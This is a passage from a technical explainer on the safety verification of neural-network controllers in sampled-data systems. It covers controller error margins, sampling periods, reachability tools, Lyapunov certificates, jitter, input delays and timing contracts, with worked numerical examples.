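They estimated L_MPC by measuring the controller's slope at 10,000 states, so they could have missed a steeper slope between those states. The accurate training leaves some room for this, since the error stays below 0.05 as long as the true L_MPC is at most 4.59, or 45% above the estimate. They also estimated the reactor's L_{f,x} and L_{f,u} numerically and used a grid to approximate the set of states for which a plan exists.

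An MPC controller may not have a Lipschitz constant. If a robot drives straight at a pillar, the best plan may be to steer hard left from one state and hard right from a neighboring state. To allow for such cases, the 2026 theorem requires only local regularity. Around almost every state, the same constraints must remain active, their gradients must be linearly independent, and the plan must be a strict local optimum. The control input then changes smoothly within a region around that state.

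For each state, the theorem also requires a training point within the distance s and in the same region. Even a very fine grid does not guarantee this, because the nearest training point may lie in another region. Alsmeier and colleagues say the spacing must be chosen by heuristics or tuning. If the controller is continuous across the boundary between regions, the same-region requirement is stricter than necessary, because the slope on both sides still limits how much the controller's output can change.

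The network's output is continuous, so near a jump in the known controller's output its error reaches at least half the jump's height, however much training data is used. The conditions of the theorem can therefore all hold only if no jump is higher than 2ε, or 0.1 in the reactor example, which would exclude the robot that swerves left or right.

One remedy is to smooth the controller before training. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) replaces the hard limits in the planning problem with a penalty that rises steeply near them and derives performance guarantees for networks that imitate the smoothed controller.

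The 2026 guarantee holds "almost surely" (with probability one). It requires the irregular states to form a set of zero volume, such as a surface in three dimensions, and a random disturbance with a continuous distribution to act in every period. The state then has zero probability of landing exactly on an irregular state. Without such a disturbance, the state could start off the surface and land on it. This probability concerns the disturbance, whereas the 99% of Hertneck and colleagues concerns the starting state.

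### Where the sampling period enters

The room r_j seems to depend strongly on the sampling period, because L_{f,x} and L_{f,u} both do. To see the dependence, take a system with a zero-order hold. By the growth bound for the differential equation,

L_{f,x} = e^{K_x·τ} and L_{f,u} = K_u(e^{K_x·τ} − 1)/K_x.

Substituting these into r_j cancels the factor e^{K_x·τ} − 1. For a state at time H = jτ in the future, the room is

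K_u·ε·(e^{K_x·H} − 1)/K_x,

which does not depend on τ. A longer period makes each displacement larger, but fewer of them fit into the horizon.

In the two-car example, K_x = K_u = 1. With a controller error of 0.1 m/s², the plan needs a margin of 0.17 for a state one second ahead, 0.64 at two seconds and 14.7 at five, so a shorter plan needs less margin. Faster sampling doesn't help, because the margins are the same whether the controller reads the state every 0.1 s or every 0.5 s. The five-second margin is much larger than the error's actual effect over that time, which is at most 1.25 m in the gap and 0.5 m/s in the speed.

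The tightening that Nubert and colleagues use has the same property. Their feedback makes deviations shrink at a rate ρ while the disturbance adds to them at a rate of at most w̄, so after a time H the deviation is at most

w̄(1 − e^{−ρH})/ρ.

The sampled version of their formula gives the same value for every period. However long the plan, the deviation never exceeds w̄/ρ.

Holding each input until the next reading does not add to the network's imitation error, because the MPC controller does the same. A network that copied it perfectly would behave identically between readings. The sampling period still affects how well the MPC controller itself performs. With a longer period, it reacts later to disturbances and has fewer inputs to choose in a plan of the same duration, so some states may have no safe plan. But the planning problem is also smaller, and there is more time to solve it.

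These MPC designs also check the constraints only at the readings. In the four-dimensional reactor, a concentration can change by up to 0.53 per minute. Liu's shrinkage is proportional to τ and would remove 0.13 from each side of a range only 0.4 wide. This is far more than the tightening for the network's error.

### Computing the worst-case error exactly

For linear systems with a quadratic cost, an engineer can compute the error without a dense grid, because the MPC controller is then piecewise affine, like a network of ReLUs. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, find the state at which the two controllers differ most by solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. These variables indicate which units of the network are active and which constraints limit the MPC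 plan. The solver covers all combinations of pieces but can rule out many without checking each one. If the error is too large, the engineer can add the worst state to the training data and train again.

A bound on the network's error ensures only that the state reaches a small neighbourhood of the target and stays there. To prove that the state converges to the target itself, Fabiani and Goulart also bound the Lipschitz constant of the error near the target, so that the error vanishes as the state approaches it. They tested both conditions on chains of two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables. They trained each network, which had at most 73 units, on 20,000 samples.

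| Case | Worst error | Tolerated error | Lipschitz constant of the error | Tolerated constant | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 22 s |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 4 min |
| c | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 24 min |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 14 min |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 19 min |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 58 min |

All six networks meet the condition on the worst error, and all but c and f also meet the condition on the Lipschitz constant. Even though c and f miss the second condition, they too performed almost as well as the MPC controller in simulation.

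The condition on the error is easy to meet in these examples. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, so a controller that always applies zero differs from the MPC controller by at most 1 and would meet the condition in cases a and b. This is plausible because the springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without control. An unstable system would be a harder test. Fabiani and Goulart also estimated numerically some of the constants used to calculate the tolerated error, so that limit is approximate, although the worst error is exact.

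Cases a and b needed far fewer training points than the reactor, which also has four state variables. But the method does not apply to the reactor, whose equations are nonlinear. The computing time also rises quickly with the number of inputs.

### Repairing an unsafe network

Sometimes a trained network keeps the system safe from most states, but a check finds one from which it drives the system into an unsafe state by the next reading. Retraining may correct this mistake but introduce another elsewhere. In *Safe-by-Repair*, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) instead change a few weights in a two-level lattice network, the type described earlier. Each affine piece of such a network has its own weights, so the piece that produces the wrong control input is easy to find.

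The repair solves two convex optimisation problems:

1. It changes the faulty piece as little as possible so that the next state is safe.
2. It adjusts other pieces as little as possible so that the maximums and minimums still select the repaired piece at that state.

The same piece may also be active elsewhere, so the repair could undo an earlier guarantee that the system avoids the unsafe states for T periods from a given safe set. To prevent this, Santa Cruz and colleagues limit how far the system can travel. Let β bound the distance it covers in the first period and L the growth of this distance from one period to the next. The repaired network keeps the guarantee if

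β(1 + L + L² + … + L^T)

is less than the distance between the safe set and the unsafe states. Both β and L depend on the size of the weights, so this becomes a limit on the repair.

This limit ignores the direction of travel. Suppose the unsafe states are 10 m away and β is 1 m. For T = 5, L can be at most about 1.2. For T = 20, L would have to be below 0.92. But L is at least 1 for a vehicle, because a difference in position doesn't shrink by itself, so T must be less than 10. A shorter sampling period reduces β and allows more periods, but the guaranteed time is still not much longer than the vehicle would need to reach the unsafe states at full speed. The original network must meet the same limit, and the two optimisation problems may have no solution even if a safe repair exists.

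If the network has a known margin, an engineer can also check a repair by bounding how much it changes the network's output. Taking a maximum or minimum never amplifies differences, so changing each affine piece by at most ε changes the output by at most ε for every input. For example, the earlier cruise controller computes max{min{0, 19 − v}, −3}. To make it start braking at 18.9 m/s, an engineer would replace 19 − v with 18.9 − v. This changes the braking by at most 0.1 m/s² at any speed, so the old guarantee still holds if its margin covers a controller error of 0.1 m/s².

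## How are margin and period chosen when a learned controller is verified directly?

Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, usually in a simulator, with rewards for good outcomes. The network does not imitate a certified controller, so it has no earlier guarantee to carry over and no reference for measuring the controller error ε. Engineers therefore have to verify the network together with the physical system. They often keep the sampling period used in training, and they choose the disturbance bound as an assumption.

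A direct check can succeed where a comparison with another controller fails. Take the scalar system ẋ = x + u + w with a safe set from −1 to 1 and a period of 0.5. The controller u = −3x tolerates a total of 1.08 for disturbance and controller error, so a disturbance of 0.5 leaves 0.58 for the error. Suppose a trained network computes −3x but clips it to ±2. At the edge of the safe set, its input differs from −3x by 1, which exceeds 0.58, so the comparison cannot certify it. A direct check can. From x = 1, the input −2 brings the state to 0.35 at the next reading, and a constant outward disturbance of 1 adds 0.65, which keeps the state within the safe set. Every other starting state in the set tolerates at least as large a disturbance. The network therefore tolerates a total of 1, twice the assumed disturbance of 0.5.

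### Following a set of states through the loop

For a nonlinear system and a larger network, a computer has to do this calculation with sets of states. Reachability analysis of the closed loop repeats four steps:

1. Start with a set that contains every possible state at a reading.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set.
3. Hold these inputs for one period and enclose every state the system can pass through under any allowed disturbance.
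4. Compare the enclosure with the specification, then use its states at the end of the period as the next starting set.

If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the whole time the enclosures cover, including between readings. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because an enclosure usually contains states that the system cannot reach.

This calculation uses two time steps. The control period is the sampling period τ, and the solver step is the length of the pieces into which the software divides each period to enclose the motion. Shortening the solver step usually gives a tighter enclosure of the same system, and the only drawback is more computing time, whereas shortening the control period changes the system and so requires a new proof.

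Enclosure errors carry over from one period to the next. Suppose the software stores one range for the state and one for the input, but not which input belongs to which state. In the scalar system with u = −3x and τ = 0.5, the computed half-width of the state range can grow from r to 3.6r over one period, with 1.65r from the state and 1.95r from the input. The true half-width shrinks to 0.30r because the input always opposes the state. After 10 periods, the enclosure is about 360,000 times as wide as the starting set. With τ = 0.05, it widens by only 21% per period, but covering the same time takes 100 periods, and the enclosure ends up about 130 million times as wide as the starting set.

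Better software keeps the link between state and input, for example by bounding the network's output between two linear functions of the state. Some error remains. If each period multiplies the existing error by λ and adds e, the total after k periods is

e(1 + λ + λ² + … + λ^{k−1}).

In the scalar system, λ is 0.30 at τ = 0.5, so the total never exceeds 1.4e. At τ = 0.05, λ is 0.90 and the total can reach 9.8e. The shorter period partly offsets this increase by reducing the effect of errors in the bounds on the network's output, since each input acts for less time. Other errors, such as those from simplifying a set's description after each period, need not shrink with the period.

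### Periods and bounds in the 2026 competition

Developers of such software compare their tools every year in a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for neural-network controllers, which had four tools and twelve benchmarks. Three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, model a controller that holds its input. The table gives their results for all benchmarks except aircraft collision avoidance.

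| Benchmark | Control period | Time covered | Periods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | proved by all three |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU network | 1 s | 20 s | 20 | proved by all three |
| Cart on a spring, two other networks | 0.5 s | 5 s | 10 | proved by all three |
| Unicycle | 0.2 s | 10 s | 50 | proved by all three |
| Single pendulum | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 | proved by all three |
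| Double pendulum, "less robust" network | 0.05 s | 1 s | 20 | proved by CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" network | 0.02 s | 0.4 s | 20 | violation found |
| Airplane | 0.1 s | 2 s | 20 | violation found |
| Attitude control | 0.1 s | 3 s | 30 | proved by all three |
| Quadrotor | 0.1 s | 5 s | 50 | proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 1 s | 40 s | 40 | open |
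| Navigation, standard training | 0.2 s | 6 s | 30 | proved by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation, robust training | 0.2 s | 6 s | 30 | proved by all three |
| Cart-pole | 0.02 s | 10 s | 500 | proved by CORA for a smaller starting set |

Sasaki and colleagues state these periods without deriving them from hardware, disturbances or a margin. For docking and navigation, the period is the one used in training. This suits a comparison of software, which needs fixed problems, but the table does not help a designer choose a period.

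The disturbance bounds are even less informative. Only the unicycle has an explicit one, an error of at most 10⁻⁴ in its acceleration. If uncorrected for the full 10 seconds, this error would change the speed by 0.001 and the position by 0.005, while the target region allows speeds between −0.3 and 0.3. JuliaReach also treats the error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover errors that vary over time.

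In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the uncertainty comes from the pilot. A network issues advice such as "do not climb" every second, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply with it. The specification requires safety for every choice over ten steps. The tools instead used a fixed rule for the pilot's choice, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so a proof for one rule does not cover a pilot who switches between accelerations. The network was safe for two of the four initial climb rates under the middle rule and for only one under the worse rule.

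The starting sets are also small. In the cruise control benchmark, the leader's position can vary by 20 m, but each car's speed is known to within 0.2 m/s. The unicycle starts in a square of side 0.05. When enclosures are too loose, the usual remedy is to split the starting set and analyse each part separately. CROWN-Reach split the quadrotor's set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, while CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

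The cart-pole benchmark runs for 500 periods, ten times as many as any other. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that its frequent control steps make the enclosures more conservative, which fits the scalar calculation above. CORA succeeded after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume.

Training can make verification easier without any change to the period. The two navigation networks have the same size and task, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust network in 2.3 seconds and the standard one in 412 seconds.

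The fourth tool, immrax, lets the network react continuously instead of holding its control input constant during each period. The specification for the single pendulum requires the angle to lie between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds onwards. The three other tools proved this for a control period of 0.05 seconds, but with continuous feedback, a simulation from a corner of the starting set reaches that range too late. A proof for one period therefore does not carry over to a shorter one, or even to continuous control, so verification has to use the period at which the network will run.

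### Guarantees without a time limit

A reachability proof usually covers only a few seconds of driving, while a car may drive for hours. The proof extends to all later times if the enclosure at the end of some period lies inside the starting set, because the same argument then applies again. Enclosures are often too loose to fit, so other methods search for an invariant set directly.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, assume a range for the measurements and use a network verifier to bound the control inputs that the network can produce from it. A linear model then gives the largest measurements that these inputs, the disturbance and the model error can cause together. If those measurements fit inside the assumed range, the system never leaves it. Engineers can estimate the range of the model error from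 data. On a cart-pole, the method certified a result five times better than one based on the network's Lipschitz constant. The method does not require the network to be continuous, so it also covers rounded outputs.

A Lyapunov function V gives a more flexible set. V is a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. With a persistent disturbance, V cannot decrease all the way to the target, so the definition does not require it to decrease within a small ball around the target. If that ball lies inside the region where V is at most some value V_r, the state can never leave the region.

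In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train one network as the controller and another as V. The disturbance bound may depend on the state, which suits effects such as friction that grows with speed. After training, a program divides the state space into boxes and checks the conditions in each, splitting any box where it cannot determine whether they hold. Bounds on the second and third derivatives of V let it check larger boxes without splitting them. The table gives results for the smallest version of V. The certified share is the fraction of the chosen state space that lies in the invariant region.

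| System | State variables | Disturbance | Certified share | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N·m, plus friction | 72% | 1 s |
| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | turning rate of 0.1 rad/s | 62% | 2 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 | 40% | 2 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | friction of about 0.02 N | 5.4% | 14 s |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | not reported | 8 min |
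| Robot arm | 8 | force of 0.025 N | not reported | 9.5 h |

For the pendulum, a standard linear design certified 23% of the state space, and an earlier method for learning Lyapunov functions certified 29%. As in the competition, the disturbance bounds are chosen rather than measured, and some are tiny. For example, the cart-pole's motor can push with 80 N, about 4,000 times the friction.

Wei and colleagues also show how to account for an inaccurate model by treating the difference between the true and modelled rates of change as part of the disturbance, provided that difference has a known bound. If the bound holds with only 99% confidence, so does the guarantee.

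Their theorem covers a controller that reacts continuously. A computer holds the input between updates, and the resulting error also counts as disturbance. The pendulum network has a Lipschitz bound of 38 N·m per unit of state, and the state can change by up to 25.4 units per second. Holding the input for a millisecond can therefore leave the torque off by up to 0.96 N·m, almost ten times the external torque in the table. To keep this error below 0.1 N·m in the worst case, the period would have to be about a tenth of a millisecond.

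A state-dependent bound could be much tighter, because the state moves slowly near the target and the held input stays accurate for longer. An engineer could add the error from holding the input to the disturbance bound before training. The certificate would then depend on the sampling period, but the invariant region would probably be smaller.

### Statistical bounds from simulated runs

When a system is too complex for any of these methods, engineers can simulate many runs and bound how often it fails. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, also record how close each run came to failing, which they call its robustness. For a small racing car in a corridor, robustness is the smallest distance from the walls during the run. From these values they compute a high-confidence upper bound on a chosen measure of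 risk, which can be an average or can focus on the worst few per cent of runs.

A simple version uses only the worst run. Suppose that in 459 independent simulations the car always stayed at least 0.3 m from the walls. Then, with 99% confidence, at least 99% of all runs under the same conditions keep that distance, because if more than 1% came closer, the chance that none of the 459 simulations did would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. If the real car's path never differs from the simulated one by more than 0.1 m, then with the same confidence at least 99% of real runs stay at least 0.2 m away.

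In the second step, Cleaveland and colleagues transfer a result from a model to a real vehicle. They bound the increase in risk by how far the trajectories of the two systems can drift apart. For some classes of systems they derive this distance from the equations, and for others they estimate it from runs of both systems. They trained controllers for the racing car and for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, and used the method to select the least risky ones. They mention that controllers verified in simulation have performed poorly on the real car.

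A run's robustness differs from the per-period margin δ. A car that never comes within 0.3 m of a wall can deviate by a total of 0.3 m during the run without crashing. It may still crash if it is displaced by 0.3 m at every reading, because several displacements in the same direction can add up before the controller corrects them. The robustness value also covers only the simulated time steps and a single sampling period, so every other period needs new runs.

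Random runs rarely include the worst disturbance. Wang and colleagues designed an attack that deliberately chooses harmful disturbances, and it found failures that extensive random simulation had missed. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) studied a network that steers an airship through wind. The network performed very well on average, but they proved that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, where unlikely gusts could make it fail.

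### Keeping the period as a symbol

Teuber and colleagues verify the physics and the network separately. They first describe a family of safe decisions, called a control envelope, and prove that any controller that stays within it keeps the system safe forever. They do this in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for programs that interact with differential equations. A verifier then checks that the network always chooses a decision from the envelope. The proof about the physics treats τ, the longest time between decisions, as a symbol, so it holds for every value.

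Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a car that must stay at a positive position p and can choose its velocity v directly. The envelope is

p + τv > 0.

During the period, the position moves in a straight line from p to p + τv. Both ends are positive, so every point between them is too. The next decision then starts from a positive position, and the same argument applies. To verify a network, it is enough to check that its output velocity satisfies this inequality for every positive p.

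Their main example is one car following another on a motorway. The leader may brake at any moment, with a deceleration of up to B. The follower can always brake with a deceleration of at least b, where b is no larger than B. Let x and v be the follower's position and speed, x₁ and v₁ the leader's, and ℓ the length of a car. The follower chooses an acceleration a and may not be able to change it for a time τ.

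In that time, the follower travels vτ + aτ²/2 and reaches the speed v + aτ. If it then brakes with b, it needs another (v + aτ)²/(2b) to stop. If the leader brakes as hard as possible from the start, it stops after v₁²/(2B). The follower's choice is therefore safe if the cars do not overlap now and

x + vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b) + ℓ < x₁ + v₁²/(2B).

This condition compares only the cars' stopping points, but it also prevents a collision before they stop. Because the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. At the next reading the follower can still avoid a collision by braking with b, so it always has a safe choice. If the chosen braking would stop the follower before the period ends, the left-hand side uses that stopping point instead.

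The part of the condition that depends on the period is

(1 + a/b)(vτ + aτ²/2).

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 6 and B = 8 m/s². A follower that holds its speed needs a gap of 21.75 m at a period of 0.1 s, 33.75 m at 0.5 s and 48.75 m at 1 s. In each case, 18.75 m of the gap covers the leader's stronger brakes. To accelerate at 2 m/s² for 0.5 s, the follower needs a gap of 39.1 m.

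The same formula can account for an error in the controller or the brakes. Suppose the car's actual acceleration can exceed the commanded one by 0.5 m/s². Changing a from 0 to 0.5 and b from 6 to 5.5 raises the required gap from 33.75 to 42 m for a period of 0.5 s. Shortening the period to about 0.25 s would roughly offset this increase.

A network that satisfies the braking condition at one period also satisfies it at every shorter period, because the follower stops further ahead the longer it waits. The pendulum network in the competition did not have this property because its specification was different. The envelope describes decisions that remain safe however soon the next one comes, whereas the pendulum had to reach a region by a deadline.

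Prebet and colleagues trained a network to brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and then checked it against the condition. The network was unsafe, and the 3.6-hour analysis produced 538 examples of crashes in the simulator's default setting. An improved network still produced 4,852. These figures count the examples the verifier found and do not measure how often either network would crash in traffic.

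They also found that the simulator did not match its written specification. In the controllers supplied with it, the "brake" action lowered a target speed instead of applying the brakes. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 would respond to "brake" by accelerating towards a new target of 15. A margin for small model errors would not cover a brake action that speeds the car up.

For a simpler cruise control with a leader at constant speed, Teuber and colleagues took 47 to 300 seconds to verify a network or list all its unsafe regions. They also examined aircraft collision avoidance, which uses a separate network for each previous piece of advice. For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks were safe, and the other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions. In one case, the network's advice to climb and then descend led to a near collision six seconds later. Each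 analysis covered the full range of heights and climb rates in the envelope's invariant set, whereas the competition used small starting sets.

A network that fails the check can still be used if the same condition runs on the vehicle as a safety filter, replacing unsafe decisions with braking or with the network's highest-ranked safe action. But this approach needs a proved envelope, which someone has to find for each kind of system.

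### Dividing up the margin

None of these methods chooses the period or the disturbance bound, but an engineer can use any of them to compare candidates:

1. List the periods that the sensor and processor allow. The network must finish its calculation within each one.
2. Bound the disturbance from recorded data.
3. At each period, find the largest total disturbance for which the verification succeeds.
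4. Divide this total among the disturbance, the model error and the controller error.
5. Verify the network again with bounds that include all three shares, so that any conversion mistakes come to light.
6. Repeat the calculation at slightly shorter and longer periods.

When a network is verified directly, the controller error is the difference between the network in the proof and the one that runs, for example after compression. It also includes errors from inaccurate motors or brakes.

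The disturbance bound is the hardest to obtain. Designers usually estimate it from the differences between measured states and the states predicted one reading earlier. If they have 459 independent differences, they can be 99% confident that the largest exceeds at least 99% of future ones. But with a period of 0.5 s, a 1% chance of a larger disturbance at each reading means one every 50 seconds on average. A worst-case proof therefore needs either far more data or a physical limit, such as the strongest wind in which the vehicle may operate.

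It is safer to record at the shortest period under consideration, because slower recordings can hide disturbances that matter at that period. For example, a gust that lasts a tenth of a second barely affects the average push over half a second. The recorded differences already contain some model error, so the separate share for model error only has to cover states and inputs that the data do not include.

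In the scalar example, the disturbance is 0.5 and the period should be near 0.5. The shares add directly here, but in other systems the controller error must first be multiplied by K_u. The table shows how much u = −3x and the network that limits its input to ±2 each tolerate in total, and how much remains after the disturbance.

| Period τ | Total for −3x | Remainder | Total for the limited network | Remainder |
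|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 1.52 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | none | 0.69 | 0.19 |

At a period of 0.5, −3x and the limited network look almost equally good, but −3x loses room quickly as the period grows because it overshoots more. If the period is certain to stay at 0.45 or below, −3x leaves more room. If a larger network or a slower processor might later raise it to 0.55, the limited network is the better choice.

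Suppose the engineer chooses −3x at 0.5 and reserves 0.1 of the remaining 0.58 for model error, which leaves 0.48 for controller error. Verifying with a total disturbance of 1.08 would use the entire margin. If the engineer expects a controller error of only 0.3, the engineer can verify with a total disturbance of 0.9, which leaves 0.18 for unforeseen effects.

The engineer has to judge how much margin to keep for such effects, and whether to treat a rare gust as part of the disturbance or as an emergency for which the vehicle has another response. The engineer also has to choose the starting states, the length of time to cover and the parts of the physics to leave out of the model. A narrower starting set or a milder disturbance can turn a failed verification into a successful one without any change to the controller, so it is best to fix these assumptions before running the verifier.

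## What if samples arrive late or the period varies?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the controller reads the state at exact intervals of τ and that each new input takes effect at once. On real computers, the time between readings varies, which engineers call jitter, and there is an input delay between a reading and the moment the resulting input takes effect. A controller misses a deadline when it hasn't finished its calculation by the time the input is due, and the old input then usually stays in place for another period. *Recent developments on the stability of systems with aperiodic sampling* (Hetel, Fiter and colleagues, 2017) attributes irregular sampling to jitter, lost data packets and competition between programs for the same processor.

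The car-following condition in the previous section covers every interval up to τ, but a proof for one exact period generally doesn't cover shorter ones. Fiter, Omran and colleagues (2014), in *Tutorial on arbitrary and state-dependent sampling*, give the example

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −2x₁ + 0.1x₂ + u,

where u is the last reading of x₁, held until the next one.

| Time between readings | Result |
|---|---|
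| 1.5 s | stable |
| 2.1 s | unstable |
| 3 s | stable |
| 4 s | unstable |
| 1.5 s and 3 s in turn | unstable |
| 2.1 s and 4 s in turn | stable |

In the unstable cases, small deviations grow until the state leaves any bounded safe set. They grow by about 7% per period when the period is 2.1 s, and by about 20% per pair of periods when the period alternates between 1.5 s and 3 s.

This system is also unstable at constant periods below about 0.2 s. The term 0.1x₂ makes its oscillations grow, and the controller has no measurement of the velocity x₂ to damp them. But a reading that is d seconds old is roughly x₁ − d·x₂, so an old reading supplies some damping. A held input is on average τ/2 old, which gives enough damping only if τ/2 exceeds 0.1 s.

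Hetel and colleagues report a theorem about linear systems whose controller would make them exponentially stable if it reacted continuously. Such a system stays stable under any sequence of sampling intervals, provided they are all short enough. With longer intervals, variation can still cause instability. Another of their examples meets the theorem's condition and is stable at a constant period of 0.18 or 0.54, but not when the two alternate.

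Alternating between sampling periods can cause instability because each period may have its own invariant set. If one set is invariant for all the periods, their order doesn't matter. In the scalar example with u = −3x, the range from −1 to 1 is invariant at every period up to 0.51 s when disturbance and controller error add up to 1, so the controller can use these periods in any order.

### Paying for jitter with the disturbance margin

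Liu's argument for all periods above a threshold uses a lemma that treats a small change of period as a disturbance. The same conversion works for jitter. Suppose an engineer has verified a controller for the period τ, but the next reading comes after τ + r, where r may be negative. Rescaling time so that the actual path lasts exactly τ multiplies its velocity by 1 + r/τ. If there is no physical disturbance, an imagined disturbance of at most M|r|/τ accounts for this change in velocity.

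Liu's lemma measures the deviation from the actual period instead of the verified one, so the denominator can be as small as τ − |r|. The cost in disturbance rate is then at most

M|r|/(τ − |r|).

With M = 1.5 and τ = 0.1 s, a deviation of 5 ms uses up about 0.08 of the disturbance margin. Liu's 2019 proof does not account for a faster replay also speeding up the physical disturbance, so M should be replaced by M + w̄ when such a disturbance is present. With this correction, a controller that tolerates a disturbance rate of 0.3 when the interval is exactly 0.1 s tolerates about 0.21 when the interval can vary by 5 ms. The deviation can differ from one reading to the next, because the original guarantee allows a different disturbance in every period.

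The same jitter reduces the disturbance margin more at a shorter period. With M = 1.5, a deviation of 5 ms reduces the margin by 0.015 at a period of 0.5 s but by 0.5 at 0.02 s. Expressed as a displacement, the reduction is the distance (M + w̄)|r| that the state can travel during the timing error, and a shorter period has a smaller per-period margin to cover it.

In the two-car example, M is 5. With a margin of 0.1 and a period of 0.1 s, the replacement controller can have an error of up to 0.65 m/s². If readings can arrive 5 ms early or late, the jitter lowers the allowable disturbance rate by 0.25, and the tolerated error falls to 0.40 m/s².

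The lemma compares states only at the readings, so safety between readings must be checked separately. For this check, Liu's shrinkage of the safe set must use the longest possible interval, which increases the shrinkage from 0.075 to 0.079 for M = 1.5 without a physical disturbance. If the original guarantee covers every instant under the larger disturbance, no extra shrinkage is necessary, because the actual path and its replay pass through the same states.

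### Late inputs and missed deadlines

A missed deadline makes the held input older. In the two-car example, the input that the continuous controller would apply can change by 0.25 m/s² in one period of 0.1 s. Each consecutive miss adds this amount to the staleness, so the tolerated controller error falls from 0.65 to 0.40 m/s² after one miss and to 0.15 m/s² after two. After three, even a replacement controller with no error exceeds the margin. A controller that always applies its input one period late has the same staleness as one that has just missed a single deadline.

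A weakly hard timing requirement limits the number of missed deadlines within a window of time instead of forbidding them. *REPOSE* (2026) uses such limits to fit security checks into a control system's schedule without compromising physical safety. The project summary *Software Synthesis with Timing Contracts for Cyber Physical Systems* lists a tool called SAW that verifies safety under weakly hard constraints.

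When the delay is known, the controller can correct for it. Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, consider a delay of n whole periods. By the time a new input takes effect, the n inputs before it have already acted, and the controller has them in memory. At each reading it therefore:

1. simulates the system from the present state under the n stored inputs;
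2. chooses an input that satisfies the barrier condition at the predicted state;
3. adds this input to the memory and removes the oldest one.

If the model is exact, the system stays safe just as it would without the delay. The only extra assumption is that the system remains in the invariant set with zero input for the first n periods, before any input arrives.

If the model is inexact, the barrier condition must hold for every state within the prediction error. For the two cars, suppose the delay is 0.2 s and the leader's speed can deviate by 1 m/s. If the controller ignored its stored inputs, it would have to allow for the state moving by up to 1.2 during the delay. With the Lipschitz constant K_h = 3.8 from the earlier barrier example, the margin term would grow by 4.6 m/s, which means 2.5 m/s² of extra braking. With the prediction, only the leader's deviation is uncertain, and it can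 change the gap by 0.2 m. The margin term then grows by 0.76 m/s, which means 0.4 m/s² of extra braking. The controller cannot correct the prediction error during the delay, so a longer delay needs a larger margin.

Singletary and colleagues simulated a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing robot, that had to stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. The invariant set contained the states from which a fixed backup controller could safely bring the robot to a small region known to be safe. The ordinary barrier condition kept the robot within its limits at 40 updates per second, but failed at 20 updates per second or with an input delay of 30 ms. A robust condition, which allowed for the input being held constant between updates and for errors in the state estimate, kept both the robot and the whole margin around its path within the limits.

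The prediction needs a constant delay. A controller can keep the delay at exactly one period by always waiting until the next reading to apply its input, even if it finishes the calculation early. This works as long as no calculation takes longer than one period.

### Timing contracts

When the software cannot keep exact times, it is easier to agree on limits. A timing contract sets a minimum and maximum for the delay and for the interval between readings. The control engineer proves that the controller works for every timing within these limits, and the software engineer makes sure that the computer stays within them.

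In *Timing Contracts for Multi-Core Embedded Control Systems* (2018), Al Khatib, Girard and Dang verify such contracts for linear systems without disturbances. Their algorithm starts with a bounded set of states around the target and encloses all states the system can reach by the next reading, for every permitted delay and interval. It repeats this until the enclosure fits inside a smaller copy of an earlier one. Since the system is linear, the sets then keep shrinking in the same proportion, and the state converges to the target.

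This proves stability but not safety. But scaling down the starting set also scales down the whole motion, so if the target lies inside the safe set, a state that starts close enough to the target stays safe.

Al Khatib and colleagues verified contracts for two controllers that had to share a processor. The second controller runs the oscillating system from the beginning of this section.

| | First controller | Second controller |
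|---|---|---|
| Delay | 0.1 to 0.35 s | 0.2 to 0.6 s |
| Interval between readings | 0.3 to 0.85 s | 0.8 to 1.15 s |
| Computing time per input | 0.12 to 0.35 s | 0.04 to 0.12 s |

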